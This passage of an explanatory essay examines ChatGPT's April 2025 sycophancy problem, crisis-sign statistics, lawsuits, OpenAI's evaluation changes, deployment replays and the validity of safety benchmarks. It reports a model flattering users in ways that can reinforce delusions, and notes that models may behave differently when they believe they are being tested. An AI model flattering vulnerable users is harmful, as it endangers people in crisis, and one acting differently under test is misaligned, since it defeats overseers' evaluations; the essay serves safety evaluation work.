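Sycophancy may cause harm even when a grader would not call any single reply unsafe. Fifty mildly supportive answers could each be acceptable but together strengthen a user's delusion.

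Other harms affect only a small share of users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated the percentages of users who show signs of a crisis in a given week. Multiplying these by the number of weekly users gives the number of people affected. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025 and more than 900 million by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026).

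| Possible sign in a given week | Share of users | People, out of 500 million | People, out of 900 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 350,000 | 630,000 |
| Explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 750,000 | 1,350,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 750,000 | 1,350,000 |

Some people belong to more than one row, so adding the rows would count them more than once. The table also counts people who may be in distress, many of whom would be in distress without ChatGPT, so it does not estimate how many people ChatGPT has harmed.

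In a trial of 10,000 users, about seven would show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. If an update raised their risk of receiving a harmful answer from 10% to 20%, the expected number who received one would rise from 0.7 to 1.4, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Among 500 million users, the expected number would rise from 35,000 to 70,000.

Rare signs are also hard to count. Suppose an automated detector catches 90% of users with signs of psychosis or mania and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Out of a million users, it would flag 630 of the 700 who show such signs and 9,993 who do not. Only 6% of its flags would be correct, and it would flag 15 times as many users as show the signs. OpenAI acknowledges this difficulty and warns that its estimates may change materially.

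### What the lawsuits allege

Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. The states allege that the company made unfounded safety claims and released models without enough testing, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states also cite sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to increase engagement and build dependency.

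Families and individual users have also sued OpenAI. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports 33 coordinated lawsuits in California. In one, a father alleges that philosophical discussions with ChatGPT led his 15-year-old son to take his own life.

OpenAI denied responsibility in an earlier case about a US teenager and said that ChatGPT had encouraged the user to seek help, according to Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release*. The company has argued that initial filings often leave out relevant circumstances. The plaintiffs' claims remain allegations, and OpenAI's weekly percentages cannot show whether ChatGPT caused a particular death. The lawsuits cover much more than the April update, which was in use for less than a week.

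### What OpenAI changed

After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. In October 2025 it added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard tests.

That month's results show why test scores need checking against real use. In automated grading of difficult mental health conversations, the share of responses that fell short of OpenAI's standards dropped from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%. OpenAI estimated the reduction in real conversations at 65%. For suicide and self-harm, the two figures were much closer, at 61% and 65%. The standards themselves are open to dispute, since clinicians who rated the responses agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

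OpenAI has since worked on risks that emerge over time. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", temporary notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to another. The company reports that safe responses in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm improved by 50%. It does not give the starting rate, so the rate could have risen from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

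By October 2026, OpenAI's published safety evaluations included tests with simulated users. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) lists mental health tests in which simulated users try to draw out bad answers, and a separate evaluation of cases that real users had flagged.

OpenAI also began replaying old conversations through new models before release. Its paper *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* analysed about 1.3 million conversations and tracked 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour. When the real rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 92% of the time. Models may behave differently when they think they are being tested, but the paper found that they took replays for tests about as rarely as they did real conversations.

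A replay might have revealed the April update's sycophancy if somebody had thought to score it. Replays are less suited to detecting cumulative harm, because users wrote the earlier messages in each conversation to another model. A replay cannot show how they would have responded to a more flattering answer.

### Whether safety benchmarks are valid

More tests help only if they measure what they are supposed to. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Measuring what Matters: Construct Validity in Large Language Model Benchmarks*. They narrowed 46,114 articles from leading conferences to 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark (a set of tasks with a scoring method). Twenty-nine experts then reviewed these articles.

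Most of the articles (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Alignment benchmarks, which test for qualities such as "harmlessness", often had contested definitions. Only 53.4% of the articles gave evidence that their benchmark was valid, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

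Nearly every article had a weakness, but that does not make nearly every benchmark useless. The review also required judgement, and pairs of experts reviewing the same article agreed moderately, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The sample excludes tests that companies developed outside these conferences, so it provides little evidence about OpenAI's internal evaluations.

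Checks on benchmarks can fail too. In *Auditing the Audit* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026), a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, the researchers audited their own attempt to check five safety benchmarks on two models. They altered the questions and calculated this ratio:

average change in score when the attribute being tested changes ÷ average change in score when only the format or wording changes

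The denominator uses whichever of format and wording has the larger effect. A high ratio suggests that the score responds more to the attribute than to superficial changes. The researchers then applied six checks to each of the ten combinations of model and benchmark:

| Outcome | Combinations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ineligible | 3 | The researchers had altered text that the scoring program did not read |
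| Unvalidated scoring | 3 | Nobody had checked how many refusals the scoring program missed |
| Failed a numerical check | 2 | A model scored 34% on questions with three options, close to chance |
| Exploratory | 2 | Both models passed every available check on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness |
| Confirmed | 0 | |

Two of the six checks were not yet in place, so no combination could have been confirmed. The zero therefore does not mean that the benchmarks failed, and Li and colleagues draw no conclusion about whether any of them is valid.

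The errors Li and colleagues found along the way are more informative. One model's score of 0.99 on a stereotyping benchmark seemed to show excellent fairness, but the program had counted the stereotypical sentence as the correct answer. Another error, which appeared while they were fixing an earlier one, made a model look completely insensitive to changes in wording. They want auditors to publish a log of such errors with their results, because readers cannot detect them from the final numbers.

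### Testing before release and monitoring afterwards

Pre-release tests produce evidence without anyone having to be harmed. They can also cover dangerous situations that would rarely occur in a small trial, and developers can repeat the tests on every version. OpenAI's failure in April is a reason to test for more kinds of behaviour and to take testers' doubts seriously, rather than to test less.

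Live monitoring can find problems that nobody anticipated. It exposed the April update's flattery within two days, probably because the flattery was common and irritated many users. It is less reliable when users like the harmful behaviour or are too unwell to report it. The worst consequences may also happen outside the chat, and a company would need a comparison group to tell whether an update had caused them.

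Monitoring also reduces users' privacy. In August 2025, OpenAI said that human reviewers examine conversations in which its systems detect a plan to harm others, and may refer imminent threats to the police. It did not refer self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. Since May 2026, adults can nominate someone whom the company may notify if automated systems and trained reviewers detect a serious risk (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026). With a detector like the one in the earlier example, for each person who showed signs of psychosis or mania, reviewers would also read the conversations of about 16 people who showed none.

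OpenAI replays conversations only from users who let the company use their data to improve models, and it removes identifying information first. Those users may differ from the ones who refuse. OpenAI says that companies usually cannot share real conversations with independent researchers, for privacy reasons. Outsiders can, however, test each new version of ChatGPT with the public questions from Cheng and colleagues' study. This would not detect rare crises, but it might well have revealed the problem with the April update.
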